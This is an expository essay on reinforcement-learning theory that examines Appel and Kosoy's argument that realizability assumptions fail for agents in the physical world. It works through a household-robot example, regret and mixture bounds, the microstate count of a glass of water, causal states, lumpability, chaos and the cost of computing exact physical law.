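# Why realizability assumptions fail for agents learning in the physical world

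## What realizability means and how learning guarantees use it

Learning theory is the branch of computer science and statistics in which researchers prove, ahead of time, how well a learning algorithm will perform. A typical theorem bounds how far an algorithm's predictions or decisions will fall short of the best possible after a given amount of data. No algorithm does well in every conceivable world, so theorists restrict the worlds that the learner might meet. They usually give the learner a set of candidate descriptions of the world and assume that one of them is exactly true, an assumption called realizability. Statisticians call a problem that meets this assumption well-specified, and they call the assumption's failure misspecification.

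Realizability can hold by construction in a board game, because the programmer can write the rules into the learner, but no such set of rules is available for a kitchen. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) contend that realizability assumptions are often unrealistic for agents in the physical world, and they give two reasons, both about size. Those reasons need to be judged with some care, because "realizability" covers several assumptions of very different strength, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat another.

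### A household robot

One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a robot that learns to move objects, clean and cook in a home where people also live. The robot is the agent. The environment is whatever turns its actions into observations and rewards, so it includes the furniture, the dishes, the people and the robot's own motors. At each step the robot chooses an action, such as closing its gripper, and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number that scores how the work is going. A policy is a rule that chooses the action based on what the robot has seen so far. If the work is divided into one-day episodes, the horizon H is the number of steps in each episode.

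A Markov state is a summary of the past that, together with the next action, determines the probabilities of everything that follows. The robot's current camera image is not a Markov state. If the robot put the last clean cup in a cupboard an hour ago and shut the door, the image shows only the door, but the cup still affects what the robot will find when it opens the cupboard. A list of where everything is would come closer, but it would still leave out the battery's charge and the plans of the person on the stairs. When the agent observes a Markov state at every step, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule for rewards.

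The hypothesis class is the set of candidate descriptions the learner starts with. If the robot's designers don't know how slippery the kitchen floor is, they might supply 1,000 complete simulators of the home that differ only in the floor's friction. Regret is the total reward the robot loses through its remaining ignorance, compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best possible policy. *√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for one family of problems, regret over n episodes grows no faster than about √n. The bound on the average regret per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√n, whereas the total regret of a robot that never improved would grow in proportion to n.

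### The forms of the assumption

For pure prediction, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) calls a regression problem realizable if the class contains the function f*(x) = E[y | x], the true average of the outcome y for each input x. If the learner forecasts a whole probability distribution, the class has to contain the true conditional distribution. Outcomes can still be random. If a cup slips from the gripper one time in fifty, the problem is realizable as long as some hypothesis in the class assigns that event a probability of exactly one in fifty and is right about everything else.

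For agents that act, theorists have placed the realizability assumption at several points. The most literal version is tabular: the learner knows a finite set of states, observes which one it is in, and assumes that these states are Markov. It need not assume anything about the transition probabilities, because its class contains every possible table of them. But the amount of experience it needs grows with the number of states. For S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, where H is not too small, Foster and Rakhlin give a lower bound on regret of order √(HSAT) for any algorithm, with the total reward per episode scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average shortfall per episode is therefore at least on the order of √(HSA/T), which stays large until T exceeds HSA. Dong and colleagues put the number of states in the board game Go at up to 2 × 10^170, which rules out any method that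 enumerates them.

Learners for larger problems therefore work with a restricted class, and the realizability assumption depends on whether that class contains models, value functions or policies. Model realizability means that a class of MDPs contains the true one. For the robot, one of the 1,000 simulators has to be right about the floor and everything else in the home. Value realizability means that a class of functions that score actions contains the optimal value function, written Q*. For each state and action, Q* gives the total reward to expect from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Policy realizability requires only that a class of policies contain an optimal one.

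Model realizability implies value realizability, which implies policy realizability. From any simulator one can compute an optimal value function, and from any value function one can read off the greedy policy, which takes the highest-scoring action in each state. Foster and Rakhlin note that the resulting classes are no larger than the original. Neither implication holds in reverse. Two simulators that differ only in how dust settles behind a wardrobe, where the robot earns nothing for cleaning, share the same Q*, so a learner that knows Q* cannot tell which is true. Li (2025) points out in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal policy can be simple even when the true dynamics and values are highly complex. For example, "put dirty plates in the dishwasher" may be optimal in a home whose physics nobody could write down.

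Many algorithms that learn value functions need a stronger property, Bellman completeness. If a function f scores the states and actions of step h + 1, its backup scores each state and action at step h by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the best f-score at the next state. A class is Bellman complete if the backup of every member is also a member. Completeness implies value realizability. All values are zero after the last step, so the backup of zero is the true value function for the last step. The backup of that function is the true one for the step before, and so on to the start of the episode.

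Value realizability does not imply completeness. The class that contains only Q* is complete, because backing up Q* gives Q* again. If one wrong function is added, the class still contains Q*, but the backup of the wrong function will usually be a third function that the class lacks. Completeness is therefore what Li calls a non-monotone assumption, one that a richer class can break. The essay *An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes this as seriously at odds with practice, where engineers enlarge their networks freely and expect no harm from it. Theorists accept completeness because a robot sees only one next state for each action it takes, and it is hard to tell an error in the scores from chance using single samples. According to the same essay, completeness is easy to obtain with a true model, since a class that contains the true MDP yields, roughly speaking, a Bellman-complete value class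 of similar complexity.

Bayesian learners state the assumption through a prior, the probabilities they assign to hypotheses before any data arrive. The prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a probability above zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites work in game theory by Kalai and Lehrer (1993) for this phrase. For a finite class of environments with positive weight on every member, a grain of truth is equivalent to model realizability. In an infinite class, model realizability can hold without a grain of truth. For example, if the robot spreads its belief evenly over all friction coefficients between 0.2 and 0.6, the true coefficient lies in the class but has probability zero, as does every other single value.

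AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, has the most ambitious prior in the literature. It gives positive weight to every environment in a vast class limited only by a computability condition. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) calls the assumption that such a large class contains the true environment "rather weak", but grants that such Bayesian agents typically function well only when the assumption holds.

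### Where a proof needs the true hypothesis

The simplest guarantee for a Bayesian learner takes a few lines to derive. Let the hypotheses f in a finite class have prior weights w(f) that sum to one, and let f(x₁…xₙ) be the probability that f gives to a sequence of n observations, under whatever actions the agent took. The Bayesian mixture forecasts with the weighted average of them all:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(f) · f(x₁…xₙ)

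No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term, and ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w(f) · f(x₁…xₙ) for every f. Taking negative logarithms turns this into

−ln ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln f(x₁…xₙ) + ln(1/w(f))

A forecaster's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the losses at each step add up to the loss on the whole sequence. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of f by at most ln(1/w(f)), however long the sequence is. Foster and Rakhlin prove this for equal weights, where the bound is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For the robot with 1,000 simulators, the bound is about 6.9 in total over its whole working life.

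Nothing so far has mentioned the true environment. It enters when one wants to conclude that the forecasts are accurate. Suppose that the observations come from a true distribution μ, and let D(μ‖f) be the expected extra log loss, over n steps, of forecasting with f instead of with μ itself. (This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Averaging the inequality over data from μ gives

D(μ‖ξ) ≤ D(μ‖f) + ln(1/w(f))

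which is the form that *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) uses for agents. If f is true, the first term on the right vanishes, and the robot's forecasts fall short of perfection by no more than 6.9 in total. On average, then, the shortfall at a single step can exceed 0.1 on at most 69 steps, out of however many millions the robot lives through. If no member is true, the first term is in general positive and grows with n. A best member that loses 0.01 per step leaves room for a total of 10,000 after a million steps, and the constant 6.9 has become irrelevant.

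How bad the mixture's forecasts can be depends entirely on how bad the hypotheses in its class are. Suppose someone leaves the kitchen door open and shut on alternate mornings. The robot has two hypotheses: that the door is open each morning, independently, with probability 0.3, or with probability 0.7. Over 1,000 mornings, each hypothesis has a log loss of about 780, as does the mixture. A forecaster that gave a probability of 0.5 every morning would have a loss of 693, and one that had learned the pattern would have almost none. The mixture bound still holds. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* concludes from this bound that bad predictions by a mixture are evidence that its class contains no good model.

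Choosing actions depends on realizability more than prediction does. *Embedded Agency* notes that AIXI's prediction loss stays bounded without realizability, but the existing optimality results for its actions assume it. The mixture bound covers forecasts about the actions the robot took. To choose well, the robot also needs correct beliefs about the drawers it has never opened.

Dong and colleagues built their algorithm on an earlier one, OLIVE. Their description of its proof makes it easy to see how a guarantee about action uses the true hypothesis. OLIVE starts with a class of candidate value functions. In each round it picks the candidate that predicts the largest total reward, runs that candidate's greedy policy, and compares the prediction with the result. If the two agree to within a margin ε, it stops and outputs the policy. Otherwise, it finds a step of the episode where the candidate's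 values differ, on average, from the reward received plus the highest value at the next state, and it discards every candidate with a large average discrepancy at that step.

Q* has no such inconsistency, whatever policy brought the robot to that step, so, barring sampling error, the algorithm never discards it. The most optimistic remaining candidate therefore predicts at least as much reward as Q*, which predicts the best reward any policy can achieve. If the reward actually earned is within ε of that candidate's prediction, it is also within ε of the best. If Q* is not in the class, this argument fails at its first step. The algorithm may discard every candidate, or the highest remaining prediction may be far below what the best policy would earn, in which case a match between predicted and earned reward doesn't show that the result is close to the best.

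Learning can be slow even when the class contains the truth. Foster and Rakhlin report a result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues that, for some classes of only S two-action MDPs that contain the true MDP, every algorithm has regret of order √(min(S, 2^H) · T), up to the maximum possible of T. Suppose a cupboard has a combination lock that opens only after one particular sequence of 20 left or right turns, and the robot's class holds one hypothesis for each of the roughly one million sequences. One hypothesis is true, and the logarithm of the class size is only 13.9. But each failed attempt rules out only one sequence, so the robot should expect to spend about half a million episodes on the cupboard. Dong and colleagues avoid such cases with a second assumption, low Bellman rank, which limits the number of independent ways the candidates' errors can vary from one policy to another.

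### Supervised learning without the assumption

Some learning guarantees hold even when no hypothesis in the class is true, and classification is the standard example. Suppose the robot has to sort objects on the floor into rubbish and belongings, and learns from examples the household has labelled. Under an agnostic guarantee, it will do nearly as well as the best rule in its class, even if none of the rules is correct. Li's version requires that, for every probability distribution over objects and labels, the learned rule's error rate exceeds the best rule's by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

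For a finite class, the robot can achieve this by picking the rule that made the fewest mistakes on its T examples. Foster and Rakhlin show that the excess error is then at most √(2 ln(2N/δ)/T) for a class of N rules, which is just under five percentage points for 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The proof does not require any rule in the class to be right. With enough independent examples, the observed error rate of every rule, good or bad, is close to its real error rate, so the robot can use the observed rates to choose among them.

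Infinite classes need a different measure of size. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain every rule that labels an object rubbish if it weighs less than some cut-off and a belonging otherwise. This class is infinite, but its VC dimension is 1 because the rules can give a single object either label, but none can label the heavier of two objects rubbish and the lighter one a belonging. Li states the classical theorem that a class is learnable in the agnostic sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Picking the rule with the fewest mistakes is then optimal up to logarithmic factors.

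The agnostic guarantee is relative. If the best cut-off misclassifies 30% of objects, a robot that misclassifies 31% has met it. Foster and Rakhlin show that under realizability, a predictor's excess squared error over the best member of the class equals its average squared distance from the true function f*, so a learner that predicts nearly as well as the best member is also close to f* on average. Without realizability, the excess error measures only how much worse the learner does than the best member, which may itself predict poorly.

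The classical theorem also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Online methods do not need this assumption. The exponential weights algorithm lowers each rule's weight according to its past losses. For bounded losses, its average regret after T rounds against the best of N rules is of order √(ln N / T) on any sequence, including one that an adversary picks. Online prediction still assumes that feedback does not depend on the learner's answer. The household's label arrives whether or not the robot classified the item as rubbish. But a robot that throws a letter away never observes the reward it would have received for keeping it, and agnostic guarantees are much harder to obtain for agents that act.

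### The argument of Appel and Kosoy

Appel and Kosoy list the assumptions that they regard as typical of the theory of interactive decision-making. One is that the outcomes of each decision are independent samples from a fixed distribution. Others are that the state of the environment follows a constant Markov law, that the distribution of outcomes belongs to a known parametric family, or that the value function of the MDP (or some related quantity) belongs to a known family of functions. Against these, for agents in the physical world, they set two claims:

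1. A description of the real world that is both exact and Markov would need an astronomically large number of states.
2. A family of distributions would have to be intractably large to contain physical law in exact form, if only because the physical world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's own.

They state both claims in one sentence of their introduction, to motivate a framework with weaker assumptions, without proving either. The first claim is relevant to the tabular form, where regret grows with the number of states. The second is relevant to model realizability and the grain of truth.

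"Intractably large" here refers more to computation than to data. For prediction, at least, the data needed grows much more slowly than the number of hypotheses, because the mixture bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. A class with one member for every string of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 members, but with equal weights, the penalty for not knowing which is true is about 693,000 in total log loss. That is a lot for a household robot, but far less than the size of the class. The reason Appel and Kosoy give is that the robot has to calculate what each hypothesis predicts in order to weigh them, and a true one would have to reproduce a home whose workings involve more computation than the robot can perform.

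Value and policy realizability are harder to argue against. Appel and Kosoy list the assumption about value functions, but neither of their two claims is about value functions or policies, and a short policy can be optimal in a world too complex to model. Both claims are also about exact descriptions. If they are true, no agent can carry a perfect model of its surroundings, but it would take further argument to show that every guarantee a household robot might rely on fails.

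## How large an exact Markov description of a physical environment is

Appel and Kosoy's first claim refers to an astronomically large state space, but they don't say how large. Thermodynamics gives a number of states for small parts of a kitchen, such as a glass of water. That number is too large for any learner that has to visit states one by one. Whether a robot needs a state that detailed is a harder question.

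### The microstates of a glass of water

A microstate specifies a physical system completely. In classical mechanics, even a single particle has infinitely many microstates, because its position and velocity vary continuously. In quantum mechanics, a system with limited energy and volume has only finitely many microstates that an experiment could tell apart, and its thermodynamic entropy is proportional to the logarithm of their number. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd converts entropy into bits by dividing it by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. This gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct quantum states available to the system.

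A glass holding 250 g of water at 25 °C has about 2^(10^26) microstates. CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, gives the entropy of liquid water at that temperature as 69.95 ± 0.03 joules per mole per kelvin, and London South Bank University's table of water's properties gives its molar mass as 18.015 g. The glass therefore holds 13.88 moles, with an entropy of 971 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, converts this to 1.01 × 10^26 bits. The number of microstates has about 3 × 10^25 digits, whereas the number of states in Go has 171. This count includes only microstates consistent with one temperature and pressure, so a robot that might boil or freeze the water would need a model with more states.

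In 1981, Bekenstein proposed the best-known upper limit on such counts, which he discusses in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* If a system has total energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R, its entropy in units of k is at most 2πER/ħc, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The energy includes the rest energy of the matter, mc². For the glass, with a radius of 5 cm, the limit is about 3 × 10^41 bits, or about 3 × 10^15 times the actual entropy.

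Physicists disagree somewhat about what this bound covers. Bekenstein considers it no longer controversial for complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak, but he does not vouch for it in large pieces of the universe, which are not complete systems. According to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), whether it holds depends on how the radius, energy and entropy are defined, and a large enough number of identical free fields would violate it. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), Hayden and Wang describe the idea that it limits information in general as folklore. In the communication channel they studied, ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the limit, but a weaker quantum resource called the zero-bit did not unless both the sender and the receiver were restricted. The figure for the water is unaffected because it is based on a measured entropy.

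Lloyd estimates that the matter and energy in the observable universe can store about 10^90 bits, based on the entropy the universe would have if all its matter turned into radiation. If gravity can also store information, the figure rises to about 10^120 bits, though Lloyd warns that an accurate account has to wait for a quantum theory of gravity.

These figures count microstates that an experiment can tell apart. A quantum system can also be in any of a continuum of superpositions of them. Bekenstein's *Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics* uses a single spin to explain why this does not increase the information anyone can read out. If someone sets the spin to up, down, left or right with equal probability, a measurement can recover at most one bit, although specifying the choice takes two. No measurement can distinguish up from left with certainty, and a theorem by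 Holevo limits the readable information to the entropy, which is one bit.

A Markov state must give the right odds for every measurement the robot might make next, so it must hold more than the readable information. If the robot can measure the spin along either a vertical or a horizontal axis, the four settings all give different odds, so an exact description needs four Markov states for one bit of entropy, and more states if there are more axes. Treating the water as a quantum system therefore makes an exact table, if anything, longer than 2^(10^26) rows.

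### What a tabular guarantee promises

Foster and Rakhlin's lower bound of order √(HSAT) means that no tabular guarantee is informative until the number of episodes, T, exceeds roughly HSA, the product of the horizon and the numbers of states and actions. Even if H and A were both 1 and the robot had completed one episode in every Planck time (5.39 × 10^-44 seconds) since the Big Bang, it would have completed fewer than 10^61 episodes. The water has about 10^(3 × 10^25) microstates, and dividing that number by 10^61 does not visibly change the exponent. Appel and Kosoy prove an upper bound of order H√(S³AT) for tabular learning in their own, more general setting, and it is uninformative until T is at least about S³.

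A tabular learner rules out no transition table in advance, so it can learn about a state only by visiting it. The water visits almost none of its microstates. Lloyd uses Margolus and Levitin's theorem that a system with energy E above its lowest level can move to a distinguishable state at most 2E/πħ times a second. From CODATA's figures, the 250 g of water at 25 °C holds about 184,000 joules more than it would at absolute zero. It can therefore change state at most about 10^39 times a second, or fewer than 10^57 times since the Big Bang. Even a robot that could see microstates would have no reason to expect to see the same one twice.

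Tabular guarantees also fail for much smaller state spaces. Since 10^61 is about 2^203, even the robot that acts once per Planck time gets no guarantee if its state holds more than 203 bits. A robot that makes one decision a second for ten years makes about 3 × 10^8 decisions, which is fewer than the number of ways 29 cupboard doors can be open or shut. Tabular guarantees are therefore useless to it in a large kitchen, even if the state records only the doors.

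### A state that is sufficient for the robot

Microstates may be the wrong thing to count, because no household robot will measure one. Bekenstein makes a similar point about entropy. A chemist measuring the entropy of a piece of iron counts atomic states, while an engineer storing data on magnetic tape counts the states of magnetic domains. Each domain state covers many atomic states, so the engineer gets a smaller entropy. The robot could also use a coarser description. It needs a state that fixes the probabilities of its future observations and rewards for whatever actions it takes, and such a state might leave out nearly everything about the water.

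Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that whether a problem is realizable can depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment. If a program shrinks a camera image before the agent uses it, one can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent, and the states differ accordingly. In one of Jiang's examples, two equally likely situations pay rewards of 1 and 0, and the learner's only hypothesis is that every situation pays 0.5. This hypothesis is wrong about both situations if they count as separate states. But if the learner cannot tell them apart, they form a single state with an average reward of exactly 0.5, so the problem is realizable.

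At the other extreme, Jiang describes how to make any random environment deterministic by moving all the random draws an episode needs into a hidden initial state. The optimal value function is then that of an agent that knows every draw in advance, and no function class available to a real agent is likely to contain it. An exact physical description comes close to this extreme, so the objection is right that a finer description can make realizability harder to satisfy without helping the robot.

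In the example with two rewards, though, each situation is drawn independently, so nothing hidden carries over to the next. Homes contain many hidden things that persist, such as a cup behind a cupboard door. The robot can always deal with them by remembering everything, because, as Jiang notes, any partially observed system is an MDP if its states are histories, the complete records of past actions and observations.

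The number of possible histories also limits how many states an exact description needs. Suppose the robot's camera takes one image a second, with 640 × 480 pixels and 256 brightness levels. Each image has about 2.5 million bits and a day of images has about 2 × 10^11, so there are about 2^(2 × 10^11) possible camera records for a day. The robot's actions add little to this. The total is far smaller than 2^(10^26), so an exact description for this robot over one day needs far fewer states than a single glass has microstates. A table of histories would still be useless, because no two days would ever produce the same history.

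Many histories lead to the same predictions, and the robot can merge them. Two histories can be merged if, for every sequence of future actions, they give the same probabilities to everything the robot might observe. In computational mechanics, the study of structure in random processes, these groups are called causal states. No exact summary of the past can be coarser, because merging two histories with different predictions would make the summary wrong about at least one of them. The number of causal states is therefore the minimum number of states in an exact Markov description for that robot.

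The number of causal states is sometimes very small. A kitchen door that is open and shut on alternate mornings has two, whatever its molecules are doing. If a robot's only sensor always reads zero, one state is enough for the whole world. Appel and Kosoy's first claim therefore cannot hold for every conceivable agent if "exact" means exact about what the agent observes.

The number of causal states can also be infinite when the hidden world is small. Suppose a cupboard either contains a cup or doesn't, someone changes this with a probability of 0.1 each hour, and the robot gets an hourly sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. There are only two hidden states. But if the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely and every reading indicates a cup, the probability that the cup is there rises from 0.80 to 0.92, 0.95, 0.96 and so on, without ever reaching its limit. Each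 of these values gives slightly different predictions, so each is a separate causal state.

A predictive state representation handles such cases by describing the state as a list of probabilities. Each entry is the probability that a particular sequence of observations will follow if the robot takes a particular sequence of actions. The cupboard needs only one entry, the probability that the next reading will indicate a cup. A system with n hidden states never needs more than n entries. The list is short, but its entries can take infinitely many values, so a finite table still cannot hold every state.

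Even without counting molecules, an exact Markov description of a robot's observations can need an enormous number of states. A robot that can move and read books can arrange 50 of them on a shelf in 50! (about 3 × 10^64) different orders and read the spines again later. Each order gives different probabilities for what the robot will see, so each belongs to a different causal state, even if people sometimes move a book. An exact Markov description of what this robot observes must therefore have at least 3 × 10^64 states.

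This answers the objection for tabular learning, but a robot that gets no reward from the books can usually ignore their order. In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) study environments where a robot can ignore part of each observation and still model exactly what it controls. Each observation combines a part that the robot controls with a part that changes by itself, such as the traffic outside a window. The controlled part has a finite number of states, usually far fewer than there are observations, and changes deterministically. In one example, ten observed states group into five controlled states with exact dynamics. An earlier method merges them further into three, which makes the results of some action sequences impossible to predict. Levine and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such representations helped robots manipulate objects using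 noisy images.

The description is exact only if the uncontrolled part develops independently of the robot's actions and each observation is enough to identify both parts. These are strong assumptions. The people in the house break the first, since their behaviour may depend on their earlier interactions with the robot in ways that are hard to predict, as Appel and Kosoy note. The closed cupboard breaks the second.

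### When merged states stay exact

Suppose that a cup is at the left end of a counter, at the right end, or in the sink, and that it moves at random with these probabilities:

| From | To left end | To right end | To sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Right end | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sink | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The robot can merge the two ends into a single state, "on the counter", without any loss, because the probability of moving to the sink is 0.2 from either end. Mathematicians call a chain lumpable when all the states in each group have the same total probability of moving into any given other group.

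If one row of the table changes slightly, so that a cup at the right end goes to the sink with probability 0.21 and stays where it is with probability 0.39, the chance that a cup on the counter moves to the sink now depends on which end it is at. The time it has been on the counter gives a clue to which end that is. When the robot has just seen the cup come from the sink, the chance is 0.20250. If the cup is still on the counter one step later, the chance is 0.20404, then 0.20423, then 0.20425. The value rises at every step and never repeats, so a change of 0.01 in the table increases the exact description from two states to infinitely many. The practical effect is very small, because a two-state model that used 0.204 throughout would never be wrong by more than 0.002. The theory of approximate states applies to agents that accept such errors.

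*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two states of a deterministic MDP with four states and two actions are merged. If an agent that has been choosing actions at random knows only that it is in the merged state, one of the actions has a 0.5 probability of taking it to a particular neighbouring state. If the agent also remembers that it has just come from that neighbour by the other action, the probability is 1. The agent can repeat that other action any number of times without leaving the merged state, and it must remember how it entered to predict exactly, so removing one state from this MDP means that exact prediction requires unlimited memory.

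When an environment has actions and rewards, a way of merging states that works for every policy must preserve the rewards and transition probabilities for each action. This condition is called bisimulation, and Allen and colleagues describe it as the strictest type of state aggregation.

### Chaos and the surroundings

All these conditions require certain probabilities to be exactly equal. They can be equal in a designed system, for example when two buttons do the same thing. We have much less reason to expect exact equality in physical processes, because many of them are chaotic. In a chaotic process, tiny differences between states grow exponentially.

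A simple chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Suppose the first number is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the robot's sensor shows only whether the current number is below or above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the readings behave exactly like tosses of a fair coin. The robot can therefore describe them perfectly without any memory, even though the rule is chaotic.

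If the threshold is moved to 0.4, the sequence of high and low readings is no longer Markov. After a high reading, the probability that the next one is low is 1/2 if the reading before was low and 1/4 if it was high. Restoring an exact Markov description requires dividing the range into smaller intervals, with a boundary at every point reached by repeatedly doubling the threshold. This gives five intervals for a threshold of 0.4, 23 for 0.41 and 104 for 0.401. Doubling an irrational threshold never reaches the same point twice, so no finite number of intervals is enough. Exact coarse descriptions of chaotic systems therefore exist, but they require boundaries in special places, and the edge of what a robot's camera classifies as "on the counter" is unlikely to be in one of them.

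Chaos also limits how far ahead a deterministic description can predict. If differences in a system double every second, a difference of one Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres, grows to about 10 cm in under two minutes, after 112 doublings. Each extra decimal place of precision extends the prediction by only about three seconds. A coarse description can give probabilities for the outcomes instead, but to be exact it has to get those probabilities exactly right, and they usually depend on some of the detail it leaves out, as they did with the cup on the counter.

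The robot could not confirm that a merged description was exact, either. Jiang proves this for a learner whose only hypothesis gives every situation an average outcome of 1/2. In one possible world, each outcome is a fair coin toss, and the hypothesis is true. In another, each situation has a fixed outcome of 0 or 1, chosen at random beforehand, and the hypothesis is wrong everywhere. If no situation occurs twice, the data look the same in both worlds, so no algorithm can do better than guess between them. A learner can tell them apart only by returning to exactly the same situation. This is possible in a simulator, but the robot cannot do it in a home, where the microstate never recurs.

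Even a full list of the water's microstates would not be a Markov description of the glass. Water evaporates, takes up heat from the counter and absorbs light from the window, so its future depends on the state of the air, the counter and whatever is emitting the light. Those depend on their own surroundings. The speed of light limits how far away an influence can start, but only very loosely. For a one-day episode, an exact description would have to cover everything within a light-day of the glass, about 26 billion kilometres, including the robot itself.

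Replacing the surroundings with random noise works well for most purposes, but it is exact only if the surroundings keep no usable trace of the glass's effect on them. A warm patch on the counter where the glass stood violates this condition.

### How much of the first claim is proved

If an exact description has to fix everything physical about the robot's surroundings, the first claim is about as certain as thermodynamics, since a single glass of water has 2^(10^26) states. If the description only has to predict what the robot observes, the claim depends on the robot: it is false for one with a broken sensor and provably true for one that can shelve and read 50 books. For the robot with the books, a tabular regret bound is useless even if the description leaves out the molecules.

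There is good reason to think that an exact description must include far more than details such as the order of the books and the contents of the cupboards. No theorem rules out a home being exactly lumpable at that level, but this would require a very large number of exact equalities between probabilities, and nothing known about friction, heat or people suggests that they hold.

An environment with many states can still have a short description. The shelf has more states than any learner could visit, but an ordered list of its 50 titles specifies any one state in about 214 bits, and a short program can simulate a robot that rearranges the books. A learner that starts with a family of such programs does not need to fill in a table with an entry for every state. To rule out realizability for that kind of learner, one has to show that no manageable family of programs contains an exact model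 of the home.

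## Why a model family that contains exact physical law is intractable

An obvious objection to Appel and Kosoy's second claim is that the known laws of physics are short. The equation of general relativity fits on one line, and the equations of the Standard Model, which covers every known particle and every force except gravity, fit on a page. A program that contained them would be small compared with ordinary software. The robot's designers wouldn't need to know the exact law, because they could start the robot with every program up to some modest length, and the true one would be among them.

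### How much data a short law needs

If the robot gives equal weight to all 2^L programs of L bits, the mixture bound limits its total excess log loss to L bits, or about 0.69L in the units used so far. Suppose the exact law takes 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. The total excess loss is then at most 69,300, so the average excess loss can exceed 0.1 on at most 693,000 steps, which take about eight days at one observation a second.

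The constants of nature add little to the program's length. The Standard Model has about 26, counting neutrino masses, and writing all of them to 100 decimal places takes 8,600 bits. Physicists have measured none that precisely, but the class contains a program for every possible value, and the robot's data would favour the right values to the extent that different values predict different data.

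A similar result holds with no limit on program length. In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, Lu asks whether a physicist who searches endlessly for the law of nature can make only finitely many errors. Historically, the only theoretical guarantee was for countable classes, whose members can be put in a numbered list. The set of all programs is one such class. If the hypotheses are deterministic, the physicist can always predict with the first one on the list that has never been wrong. Each error eliminates a hypothesis, so if the true law is number 1,000, there can be at most 999 errors.

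A further question is whether any program describes physics exactly. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) argues that a Turing machine can compute every function that natural laws or human brains can compute. The argument relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which is widely accepted but unproved and places no limit on how long the computation takes.

If physics is computable, the objection is right about data. Learning with a class that contains the exact law can take little data, at least for prediction. But using the law to make a prediction also requires specifying what it applies to and then computing the prediction.

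### The starting state

The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* measures a pattern's complexity by the smallest Turing machine that produces it, and claims that the whole universe can be simpler than the Earth by this measure. A program that prints the universe needs only the laws of physics, but a program that prints just the Earth also needs a pointer to where the Earth is. The robot's hypotheses need a pointer too, because they have to predict the images from one particular camera.

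It takes only about 350 bits to pick out one cubic centimetre of the observable universe and one second of its history. Those bits and the physical laws are enough for a program to compute what happened there only if the universe began in a simple state and chance has played no part since. If chance influenced which books a household bought, for example, the program has to either record the outcome or give probabilities for it.

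The glass of water shows how different these two options are. A class could have one hypothesis for each microstate, combining the law with the water's exact initial state. This class would have about 2^(10^26) members, so the robot could lose up to 10^26 bits learning which is true. A forecaster that treated every possible camera image as equally likely would lose about 2.5 million bits a second. The mixture bound is therefore no better than this uniform guessing until the robot has watched the glass for 1.3 trillion years, more than 90 times the age of the universe.

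Alternatively, a single hypothesis could combine the law with a thermal distribution, which gives the probability of each microstate at a given temperature. Besides the law, the hypothesis needs only a few numbers for the temperature, the amount of water and the shape of the glass, which add a negligible amount to what the agent must learn.

The two approaches make identical forecasts if the robot weights the separate microstates by their thermal probabilities. Both average the law's predictions over all the microstates, and new observations change the average in the same way. They differ only in the benchmark used to measure the robot's loss. The 10^26 bits are the most the robot can lose compared with someone who knew the microstate from the start. The thermal hypothesis treats the microstate as chance, so this loss is not counted.

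Whether the thermal hypothesis is true depends on what we take the environment to be. If the water started in one definite microstate, the true environment is whatever follows from that microstate, and the thermal hypothesis is a mixture that gives it a weight of around 2^-(10^26). This is a grain of truth, but too small to be useful. If a random process chose the microstate with thermal probabilities, the hypothesis is exactly true. The robot can't tell these cases apart, because it encounters this water in this starting state only once. Quantum mechanics allows a third possibility. Water entangled with its surroundings has no definite microstate of its own, and a thermal state could be a complete description of the water alone.

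Even then, "exactly thermal" is an idealisation, because the molecules of water that someone poured ten minutes ago still carry scrambled traces of the pouring. The home is nowhere near thermal equilibrium, and no temperature determines the probability that there is a cup in the cupboard. The designers would need an exact distribution over homes and the people in them. A program that applied physical law to a simple early state of the universe and calculated forward for 13.8 billion years might supply one, and it could still be short.

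### Computing what a hypothesis predicts

No robot could run such a program, even for the glass of water alone. Storing a single microstate takes 10^26 bits, which would fill about 13 trillion one-terabyte drives, and the thermal hypothesis requires an average over all the microstates. If the water is treated as a quantum system, the general method on an ordinary computer needs 2^n complex numbers for n two-state particles, or about 10^15 for only 50 particles. A quantum computer would avoid this growth, but it would need roughly as many quantum bits as the water has bits of entropy.

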